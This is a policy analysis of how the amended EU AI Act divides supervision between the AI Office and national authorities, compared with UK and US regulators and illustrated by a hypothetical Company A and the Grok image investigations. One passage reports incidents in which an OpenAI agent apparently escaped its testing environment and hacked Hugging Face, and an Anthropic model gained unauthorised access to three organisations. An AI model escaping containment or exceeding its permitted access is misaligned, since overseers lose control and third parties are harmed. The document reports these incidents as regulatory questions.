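*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act, which divides oversight of AI systems between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. Under the new version, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The same applies if the two developers belong to one "undertaking", roughly a corporate group.

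The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

Four exceptions return systems to national authorities even though one company or group made both the system and the model.

| AI systems that stay with national authorities | Example |
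|---|---|
| Systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act | Software that reads scans inside a medical device |
| Systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | A tool that prevents dangerous failures in a gas or water supply |
| Systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions, in so far as they fall under Article 74(6) | A bank's loan tool, running on a general-purpose model that the bank trained itself |
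| Systems for the administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8) | A tool that helps judges interpret the law |

Article 74(6) normally makes a country's financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that financial institutions supply or use in their financial services. It does not mention the police or border authorities, so the reference to it only makes sense for financial institutions. None of the four exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

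The financial exception depends on who provides the system, not on what it does. If Company A sold banks a ready-made loan tool, the AI Office would supervise Company A, because it is not a financial institution. The national financial supervisor would supervise only the banks' use of the tool. This distinction may confuse even officials. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the exception covers systems "used by" financial institutions, but the law's wording is "provided by". Under the guide's reading, the financial supervisor would supervise Company A's tool itself.

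Germany had asked for something closer to that reading in its comments on a February draft, which appear with other governments' views in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). It wanted to exempt AI for credit scoring and insurance altogether, so that the AI Office would not displace established financial supervisors. It also objected that the choice of supervisor would depend "arbitrarily" on who developed the model rather than on the system's risk. The final exception covers only part of what Germany wanted.

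The AI Office's exclusive power extends to a deployer only if the deployer also provides the system or belongs to the provider's group. A hospital that uses Company A's assistant therefore answers to its national authority for that use. The Netherlands had argued for leaving deployers out because it feared that AI Office staff who didn't know the field might inspect courts or government departments that used a general-purpose model. It would also be impractical for one office in Brussels to supervise every business in the EU that uses a popular assistant.

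The disadvantage is that a design fault and misuse can look alike from outside. If the hospital's assistant gave staff the wrong dose, the national authority would examine how the hospital used it, while the AI Office would examine whether Company A designed it properly. Each regulator might reasonably suspect that the organisation the other oversees was to blame.

### Company A's four systems

The table applies these rules to Company A's model and the four systems that run on it. It covers only the AI Act.

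| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises its deployer | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | AI Office | Not applicable | Documentation, information for companies that build on it, copyright policy |
| Public chat assistant, from Company A | AI Office | Nobody; private users have no duties | Telling users that it is AI |
| Loan tool, built by the bank | National authority, normally the financial supervisor | The same authority | Bans on harmful practices only; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
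| Customer service agent, built by the phone company | National authority | The same authority | Telling customers that it is AI |
| Water network tool, from Company A | National authority if the tool is a safety component, otherwise the AI Office | National authority | Bans on harmful practices only; high-risk rules from December 2027 if it is a safety component |

The AI Act would do little about the faulty update in December 2026. The chat assistant could meet the requirement to tell users that it is AI and still get a family's budget wrong. The high-risk rules would require the loan tool to be suitably accurate, but they would not apply for another year.

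Even then, the high-risk rules will not apply to a loan tool that the bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The amended law does not settle whether a new version of Company A's model would count as a significant change to the bank's tool. Banks therefore have a reason to launch such tools early and alter them as little as possible. Financial supervisors could still apply banking law to these tools in the meantime.

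Who supervises the water tool depends on whether it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a tool that only improves efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The original Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so a tool that runs pumps according to pressure readings would probably qualify.

Company A could try to avoid this by selling the tool as a way to save electricity. If that description held up, the AI Office would supervise the tool, and Company A would also escape the high-risk rules, which would probably matter more to it. A national authority could reply that the tool had already burst a main. Company A might then argue that the flooded street had endangered nobody. The general definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the provision that brings efficiency tools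 back under the high-risk rules mentions only health and safety.

### How national authorities and the AI Office work together

A national authority cannot enforce the AI Act against Company A's chat assistant, but if it has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact for the AI Act. The request must name the company and describe the facts and the rules involved.

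The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it acts, it must keep the national contact informed of major developments and the outcome.

Four months is a long time for an authority that already has a well-founded suspicion. Britain's CMA has ten working days to settle a dispute over who takes a competition case. But the AI Office also has to assess the evidence, and a deadline is better than the open-ended wait that India's Competition Commission faced.

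A national authority investigating a system it oversees may also need information about another company's model. If the authority cannot get that information despite all appropriate efforts, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. A financial supervisor could use this procedure to find out what Company A's update had changed.

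However, the procedure covers only investigations of high-risk systems. An authority looking into the phone company's agent could not use it, because a customer service agent is not normally high-risk. The authority could instead ask the Commission under Article 88 to use its own powers over the model, but the article sets no deadline for a reply. The phone company could also complain directly to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

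Before the AI Office bans, restricts or recalls a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority. It must also consult national authorities "where appropriate". An earlier draft made consultation optional, and Austria asked for it to be mandatory. National authorities still have no veto of the kind that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority holds over the FCA.

Reports of serious incidents may not reach regulators in the country where the harm happened. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report such incidents to it, and it must promptly tell the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If Company A's representative were in Dublin and the harm occurred in Porto, the AI Office would have to tell Ireland's authority, but the law would not expressly require it to tell Portugal's. Portugal had asked in February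 how the reports would be coordinated with national authorities where an incident occurred.

Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents from the authority that supervises a system. An equality body that suspected discrimination in the bank's loan refusals could ask the financial supervisor for the bank's test results. If the supervisor did not have them, it would have to request them from the bank. The equality body would also keep any existing power to question the bank directly.

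In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities called for clear limits on the AI Office's role and for protection of their own independence. The final Article 77 states that it does not affect the powers or independence of such bodies.

### Limits on sharing evidence and imposing fines

The AI Office may use information it collects while supervising AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". If its staff found signs that Company A's assistant was breaking data protection law, they could not use the documents they had collected to build a data protection case. According to the new law's introduction, authorities can reuse information about very large platforms between AI Act and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees.

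The Commission itself faces this restriction because it enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened a Digital Services Act investigation into the platform X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 December an AI Act ban on systems that create such images without consent began to apply. If the Commission opened a second case under that ban, X could refuse to let it reuse documents from the first, and officials would then have to request them again.

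The restriction protects companies from having answers they give under one law used against them under another. But it also leads to duplicate requests, which regulators usually try to avoid, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 77, which lets bodies that enforce other laws obtain AI Act documents for their own work. The European Union's amending regulation does not set out how the two rules fit together, so a court may have to decide.

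EU law also restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct. This principle, *ne bis in idem*, comes from criminal law but can apply to large administrative fines. According to the amended law's introduction, authorities should take account of any final fine for the same conduct under another law, so that the total is proportionate. If the Commission had already fined a company €100 million under the Digital Services Act, the AI Office could still fine it, but would have to consider the first fine before setting its own. British competition law protects companies more in this respect, since only one authority can use its Competition Act powers in a given case.

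If Company A's assistant hid an advertisement in its answers, the AI Act and four other EU laws on data, consumers and digital services could all be relevant. This example comes from the *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, written by the DMA High Level Group, a group of EU digital regulators. The regulators complained that the laws use inconsistent terms for AI and called for more coordination, but they did not propose a rule for deciding which regulator should act first.

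### If the AI Office does not act

The Netherlands warned in February that if the AI Office had exclusive competence and declined to take a case, national authorities could not step in even if they suspected a breach. The final law requires the AI Office to give its reasons within four months but does not let the national authority proceed after a refusal.

The AI Office also has more freedom to refuse cases than governments first planned. An early draft required it to open proceedings when it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Governments later made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, and the final law keeps it optional. This lets a small office concentrate on serious cases, but one refusal can end a case under the AI Act.

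Two governments proposed keeping national authorities involved. Ireland suggested that the AI Office should deal with AI in very large platforms only if the authority in the provider's home country had not already acted on the same breach. Ireland wanted to see first whether the existing division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office's exclusive power to cross-border cases. The final law adopted neither proposal.

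The AI Office is responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Spain argued that this could undermine the Office's independence as a supervisor. A regulator may be slow to find fault with a product it has approved. The final law requires the Commission to delegate the checks to independent testing bodies, though these act on the Commission's behalf.

A refusal would leave a gap only under the AI Act. A consumer authority could still act if Company A's assistant misled people, and a data protection authority could act if it misused their data. But if the only problem was that the assistant didn't tell people they were talking to AI, those authorities might have no case.

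### Can a provider change its supervisor?

Poland worried that companies would separate models from systems on paper. Under an earlier version of Article 75, the AI Office was responsible only if the "same provider" had developed both the model and the system. Company A could have moved its chat assistant into a subsidiary, which could then have claimed to be a different provider. Article 75 now also covers the "same undertaking", so the AI Office supervises systems from anywhere in the group.

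The law does not define "undertaking", however. Italy and Czechia complained that the word was unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead. In EU competition law, an undertaking usually includes every company that a parent controls, so a wholly owned subsidiary should count. A firm in which Company A held 40 per cent of the shares would be harder to classify. Poland wanted the test to depend on how the companies worked together in practice, not on their legal form.

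The words also do not cover independent companies. The Act's definition of a provider, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a company that has a system developed and sells it under its own name. If Company A built an assistant for the phone company to sell under the phone company's brand, the phone company would be the provider and a national authority would supervise the assistant. Such deals are common and may have nothing to do with avoiding a regulator.

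Company A would gain little from arranging its business this way. Its model would stay under the AI Office. If the phone company sold the branded assistant across the EU, authorities in all 27 member countries could examine it and act in their own markets, and many companies would rather deal with just one supervisor.

Some companies might still want to avoid the AI Office's penalties. If a company ignores an order about an AI system, the AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €73 billion could owe €10 million a day, five times the maximum it would face under the EU's rules for critical suppliers to banks.

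Moving to another country would not help a provider choose its regulator either, because the AI Office, unlike a lead authority under data protection law, supervises the same models and systems wherever the provider is based. Changing a product's description might help, as with the water tool.

### One national authority or many

Each EU country decides which authorities enforce its share of the AI Act. Ireland gave the work to existing regulators. By September 2025 it had named 15 authorities, including its central bank, communications regulator and data protection authority, and it planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Spain set up a specialist agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023.

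The Irish approach uses people who already know each industry, but the 15 authorities may struggle to find enough AI specialists, much as British sector regulators struggle to find competition specialists. A company that sells the same assistant to banks and hospitals may also have to explain it to two regulators.

A central agency can put its specialists in one team, but that team then has to learn about banking, hospitals and water networks. The two designs differ less than they seem to, because even a country with a central agency may share the work. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that a separate authority may check high-risk systems in finance and law enforcement.

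Both designs need funding and a clear division of work. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission warned that its success would depend partly on countries properly designating and funding their authorities. The results can't be compared yet because the high-risk rules, which will give national authorities most of their work, don't yet apply.

### Staff and first cases

The amended law promises the AI Office adequate resources, but only as far as the EU's budget process allows. The research organisation Pour Demain considered the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That figure covers only models, so the office will need more people for the AI systems it now supervises.

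The AI Office can appoint outside experts and, if national authorities agree, borrow their investigators. It can also ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf. Sweden feared that such requests could disrupt the authorities' own work and asked for a right to refuse those that were too demanding.

The AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, while fines go into the EU's general budget. Unlike the American bank regulators, the Office has no fees to lose if a company moves to another supervisor.

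The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

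Some of the requests followed incidents during the summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office asked for more information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

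On 11 September a Commission spokesman threatened to go further, saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, however, the AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone or recalled a model.

The AI Office may not have the power to punish what happened during the tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies could argue that they never intended to test their agents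 outside the laboratory.

The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on the market. Its provider has a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an agent that hacks other companies is evidence of such a risk. If the exemption does apply, the AI Office could be the only authority able to enforce the duties on models, yet be unable to act on a dangerous model until its provider puts it on the market.

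## What happens where no regulator is responsible for the model itself?

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce to whoever uses AI in their field, so the FCA deals with a bank's loan tool and Ofcom with a phone company's customer service agent. American federal agencies work in much the same way. In both countries, an authority can act against the company that built the model only if one of these existing laws covers it.

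A scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, tested the British approach in early 2026. Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where people shared the images, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The data protection regulator could investigate both X and xAI, but only over their use of personal data.

### Regulating AI where people use it

The Conservative government set out the British approach in a 2023 white paper. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to add binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that year's King's Speech, the Labour government promised only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill, as Jones noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026).

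Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister in Keir Starmer's government, defended this choice in the House of Lords on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She argued that AI's uses are too varied for one set of rules, and that existing regulators understand the risks, customers and competition in their own sectors. The government therefore wanted to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". In January it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. Lloyd also rejected a single AI regulator for legal services, saying it might duplicate existing work and create uncertainty.

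Relying on sector regulators makes sense for harms that depend on the setting. The FCA knows more about unfair loan refusals than a new AI regulator would, and a drinking-water inspector knows more about pumps. The argument is less convincing for a fault in the model itself, which may appear in a bank and a water network at the same time.

Lord Harper, a Conservative, also opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. He asked why the government had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate across sectors. Lloyd repeated that regulators knew their sectors and added that laws such as the Online Safety Act already applied to AI.

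That answer explains why ministers want financial regulators to oversee AI in banks, but not why they dropped binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Such rules could have left financial regulators in charge there. The Online Safety Act was also an awkward example, because four months earlier Ofcom had announced that the Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images. Harper's proposal would not have solved that problem either, because a duty to follow common principles would not have given Ofcom any power over xAI.

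Harper's point about speed was stronger. He warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament and ministers discussed for years while the technology changed. A law on AI models could go out of date in the same way, particularly if it listed the kinds of product it covered.

The British government's AI Security Institute examines models directly. According to Lloyd, it has tested more than 30 models, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But the institute is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to fix a model. It also concentrates on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, so it would have little reason to check how Company A's model handles a missing payslip.

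### Four regulators in one forum

Four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The forum is voluntary and cannot decide which member takes a case. The rules for allocating competition cases do not help with most AI cases, because they apply only when several regulators could enforce the Competition Act.

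DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026, discusses AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as making a booking or a payment with limited supervision. It uses the example of a large shop whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds. All four regulators might take an interest in this example.

| Regulator | What might bring the assistant within its powers |
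|---|---|
| ICO | It decides by itself whether to offer a customer credit |
| FCA | It recommends insurance or store credit |
| Ofcom | It searches other shops' websites to compare prices |
| CMA | It stops customers from getting refunds, or exchanges sensitive information with competitors |

Ofcom's place in the table depends on what the assistant can search. If it searches only the shop's own catalogue, it is probably not a search service under the Online Safety Act. An update that lets it compare prices elsewhere might make it one and so bring in Ofcom, even if nobody at the shop intended that. The provider would then have to assess the risk of customers finding illegal content.

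The four regulators agree that existing law still applies to AI agents, and that an organisation remains responsible for complying with it even if its agents act on their own. But the DRCF accepts that responsibility can be hard to establish when several agents work together. One agent's mistake can spread to the next, and agents that look harmless individually can cause harm as a group. The paper suggests mapping such systems to show which agent does what. It also calls for clear rules on when an agent must ask a person for approval.

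Holding the shop responsible gives its customers someone to complain to. It also gives the shop a reason to demand improvements from the model's developer, though a corner shop has much less influence over a technology company than a supermarket chain does. If the shop can neither inspect the model nor persuade the developer to change it, the regulators may have to make the shop stop using the assistant.

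The forum also leaves out some regulators that might deal with a general-purpose model, including those for water, energy and rail. If Company A's update caused both odd loan refusals and a burst water main, the FCA could raise the refusals at the forum, but Ofwat would not be there to report the burst main.

The DRCF has also advised firms through its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot scheme that answered questions involving more than one regulator, so a firm did not have to approach each separately. A successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, began in October 2025 with a series on AI agents that included a call for views, a webinar and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

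The forum's summary of that series, DRCF (2026), reports that firms wanted regulators to take a consistent approach and agree on common standards. Firms also said that responsibility becomes fragmented when another company's agents work inside their systems, and that relying on a few model providers can spread failures. Smaller firms wanted clearer guidance on data protection. The DRCF considers the pilot a success, but its summary gives no figures on how many firms received advice or whether it saved them time. The requests for consistency suggest that the forum had not yet solved the problem it was set up to address.

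### How the Grok investigations began

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could upload a photograph of someone and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 of the resulting images sexualised children. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

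Grok was available both inside X and as a separate service. Many of the images spread on X, but a person could also make one privately on the separate service, and this difference determined what Ofcom could investigate.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users. The ICO had contacted X and xAI by 7 January. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. On 15 January, Ofcom reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

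The investigation concerned X's duties under the Online Safety Act. X had to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, take proportionate steps to keep such content away from users, and quickly remove any it became aware of. It also had to keep pornography away from children. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

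On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was not investigating xAI as well. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not apply to everything the chatbot produces. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service.

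Ofcom could still investigate that service's age checks. If Grok produced pornography, xAI had to use effective checks to keep children from seeing it, and Ofcom was considering a case on those grounds. The entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction is therefore too broad. But age checks do not protect a child whose photograph somebody else uploads to Grok.

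The same day, the ICO (2026) opened investigations into whether X and xAI had used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built suitable safeguards into Grok. The investigations cover Grok's development and deployment, so the ICO can examine decisions xAI made before anyone uploaded a photograph. It can order changes and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

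### What each regulator could reach

The two regulators had different powers because the laws they enforce cover different things. Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* explains that data protection law can apply whether an image is public or stays in a private chat. The ICO needs only to show that a company handled somebody's personal data. Ofcom can usually act only if the case involves a service on which users can share or search for content.

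| What happened | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| People shared Grok's images on X | Can investigate X | Can investigate X and xAI if the images show real people |
| Someone used the separate Grok service to make an illegal image of a real person and kept it | Cannot investigate how Grok created it | Can investigate xAI |
| The separate Grok service showed a child pornography | Can investigate xAI's age checks | Can investigate only how xAI used personal data |
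| xAI built the model without suitable safeguards | Has no general power over the model | Can investigate safeguards for personal data |

The images on X fell under the jurisdiction of both Ofcom and the ICO. Ofcom could ask whether X had removed them quickly enough, while the ICO could ask whether the companies had been entitled to use the victims' photographs at all. A decision in one case would not settle the other, and both regulators could fine X.

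The separate Grok service fell into a gap in online safety law, although the ICO could act on images of real people. Tajuddin, Bell and Ludlam write in *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok* that the technology "manages to slip through the cracks" while the platform gets the attention. That describes Ofcom's position better than British regulation as a whole. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the ICO's investigation arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's.

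Images that did not show a real person would leave a larger gap. If the separate service produced a sexual image of an invented child, possessing it would be a crime, and the police could pursue the user. But the image might not contain anyone's personal data, so the ICO would have a much weaker case against xAI. The ICO could still ask whether xAI had used real children's photographs to train the model.

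The gap affects chatbot conversations as well as images. Suppose a chatbot that does not search the web encourages a lonely adult to take a dangerous dose of medicine. Ofcom would probably have no power over the conversation, and the ICO might find nothing wrong with the company's use of data. The CMA could act if the company had misled its customers about the chatbot, but an honest warning in the terms of service would make that harder.

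### Ten months later

On 17 February, Ofcom published a notice about a test of X and of Grok on X. Its researchers carried out the test in February and March with their own accounts and devices. Ofcom gave a further update on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X corrected this after Ofcom raised it.

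Ofcom then set aside its examination of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. It would concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content, including those to protect people from non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse images. This narrower case may finish sooner. However, the fault that X corrected was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

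X's measures in January may have done more to reduce the harm, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. Ofcom's page on the case contains no finding of its own about this.

As of early December, neither Ofcom nor the ICO appeared to have published a final decision, though Ofcom had said it aimed to give another update before the end of the year. Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster, concluding in June that the Grok images had broken Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

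The British delay is partly due to fair procedure, which requires Ofcom to publish a provisional decision and hear X's reply before reaching a final one. Ofcom also has limited powers to act in the meantime. It can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. But Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee in October that a temporary order requires almost as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

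Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek a temporary order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the risk is urgent. The committee might also consider letting Ofcom issue interim orders to companies without going to court. Italy's data protection authority used a power of this kind against ChatGPT in 2023. But Ofcom could not have used the proposed power against the separate Grok service unless Parliament had also extended the Online Safety Act to cover it.

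### The European cases

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case concerns the risks of adding Grok's functions to X in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts to users.

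The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle, a legal scholar, published an analysis of it. None of X's three yearly reports on the risks of its service had mentioned Grok, and one had classified the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of the network or closely connected to it. A duty to assess risks has little value if a company can leave such a product out of its reports.

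Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which leads data protection oversight of X for the whole EU, announced on 17 February that it had also opened an inquiry. The inquiry covers images made with Grok within X and published there, so in the EU too, two authorities are examining the same images under different laws.

When the scandal broke, the AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and the Act's ban on systems that make such images was still to come. European authorities therefore relied on platform and data protection law, much as British regulators did. Unlike the UK, the EU now has an authority with some power over the model.

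### Did coordination work?

The ICO and Ofcom said they were in close contact, and they published their statements on the same day. Each described what the other was doing. The statements showed that Ofcom was examining the network and that the ICO was also examining the company behind the model. Neither regulator had to guess whether the other would act, as it would in a volunteer's dilemma.

The limits on Ofcom's power also did less damage because the ICO could investigate xAI under a law that clearly applied. Ofcom did not have to stretch the Online Safety Act to cover private conversations with a chatbot, which may have avoided a long court case over its jurisdiction like the one between the FTC and AT&T.

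There is less evidence that coordination saved time or spared the companies duplicate work. The two regulators made separate urgent inquiries to X and xAI within days of each other. Some separate requests were unavoidable because the regulators needed answers to different questions. Much of their cooperation is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they later combined their requests.

Coordination through the DRCF, like a memorandum, could not give Ofcom or the ICO new powers. Ofcom could pass its concerns about xAI to the ICO, but the ICO could use them only to enforce data protection law.

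The ICO has come closest to regulating models in Britain. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, ten leading developers of general-purpose models had changed their data protection practices or promised to by October 2026, after the ICO intervened. The ICO then turned to AI agents. Its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

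The ICO might even have some power over Company A's faulty update. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the update led the bank to rely on a wrong income and the phone company to chase a debt that did not exist. The ICO could question both firms and might trace the errors to Company A. But it could do nothing about the water network, because a pressure reading is not personal data.

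### New offences and new duties

Parliament has since made it easier to punish the people who make such images. Sharing intimate images of adults without their consent was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, creating such an image, or asking an AI tool to create one, has also been a crime. Tajuddin and colleagues describe further offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which is also meant to criminalise "nudification" tools.

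The offence for users closes a gap in the law, but the police still have to find people who made images in private. One change to Grok could prevent thousands of images that the police would otherwise have to investigate individually.

The offence for suppliers is closer to the source of the problem. Computing reported that the government's plan targeted tools specifically designed or adapted for nudification or child abuse images. An app made only for nudification would clearly be covered. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it built the model for many purposes and that users abused it. A court's response might depend on how the developer had advertised the model and what the developer knew.

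Ministers also promised in February to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would remove the main obstacle Ofcom faced in the Grok case, because private conversations with a chatbot would no longer fall outside the Act. Ofcom would still not be a general regulator of models, because the duties would cover only illegal content and not harms such as bad budgeting advice to a family.

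### The United States

American federal agencies also apply existing laws to AI in their own fields. A bank regulator, for example, can examine a bank's AI lending tool. The FTC can act where no specialist agency is responsible, although it has no power over banks or over phone companies' work as common carriers.

In March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write rules for AI. The reasoning is similar to Baroness Lloyd's and has a similar weakness. Existing agencies know their industries, but none has general responsibility for a model that many industries share.

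The FTC could sue Company A if the company advertised its model as reliable after learning that the update had broken it. Without a misleading claim, the FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair, meaning that it caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The harm to a family that relied on a wrong budget might meet that test. But the FTC has no general power to make developers test a model before release, so it would normally act after the harm had occurred.

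Bank regulators may be able to inspect Company A without waiting for the FTC. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks, and supplying a model might count as one. But like the European overseers of critical suppliers, they would examine Company A only as a supplier to the financial sector.

American law also covers the sharing of sexualised images more easily than their creation. Since May 2026 the FTC has been able to enforce the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act can stop an image from spreading, but it does not require the model's developer to prevent new ones. Macfarlanes notes that California's Department of Justice investigated Grok, so a state can act where federal powers are limited.

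The federal arrangement that comes closest to overseeing the AI model itself is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

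Under these dates, companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors could begin by learning how each company works, but they will have no common measure for comparing companies until the standards exist. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, much like an American bank regulator that loses fees when a bank leaves.

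An audit could still uncover problems that no agency would otherwise see, because an auditor can look inside the company before a product causes harm. The accord covers developers directly, so it applies whether or not a bank, phone company or water company uses the model. If a company publicly promised to follow the standards and then ignored them, the FTC might treat the broken promise as deceptive.

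The accord gives no federal agency a new power to order repairs, and it binds only developers that have joined. Company A would therefore not be audited under the accord unless it had joined. If it had, an auditor might discover that it released updates without testing them on incomplete records. The auditor could tell the company to change its procedures, but the faulty model would stay in use until Company A chose to repair it or an agency found grounds to act under another law.

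## Would concurrent jurisdiction work for one model used in many sectors?

British competition regulators enforce the same law and mostly deal with companies they already know. The regulators that might act on Company A's model apply different laws and are not used to dealing with the company that built it, and some have no power over that company. A fault in the model can also affect every industry that uses it at once, while each regulator sees only the harm in its own sector.

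### Where the comparison with utilities breaks down

When the CMA leaves a competition case to Ofcom, little is lost, because both enforce the same prohibition. If a financial regulator took the case of the faulty update and the water regulator did not investigate, nobody would check whether the water network was safe. The two could still agree which of them should investigate the fault in the model, but only if the law allowed both to investigate it.

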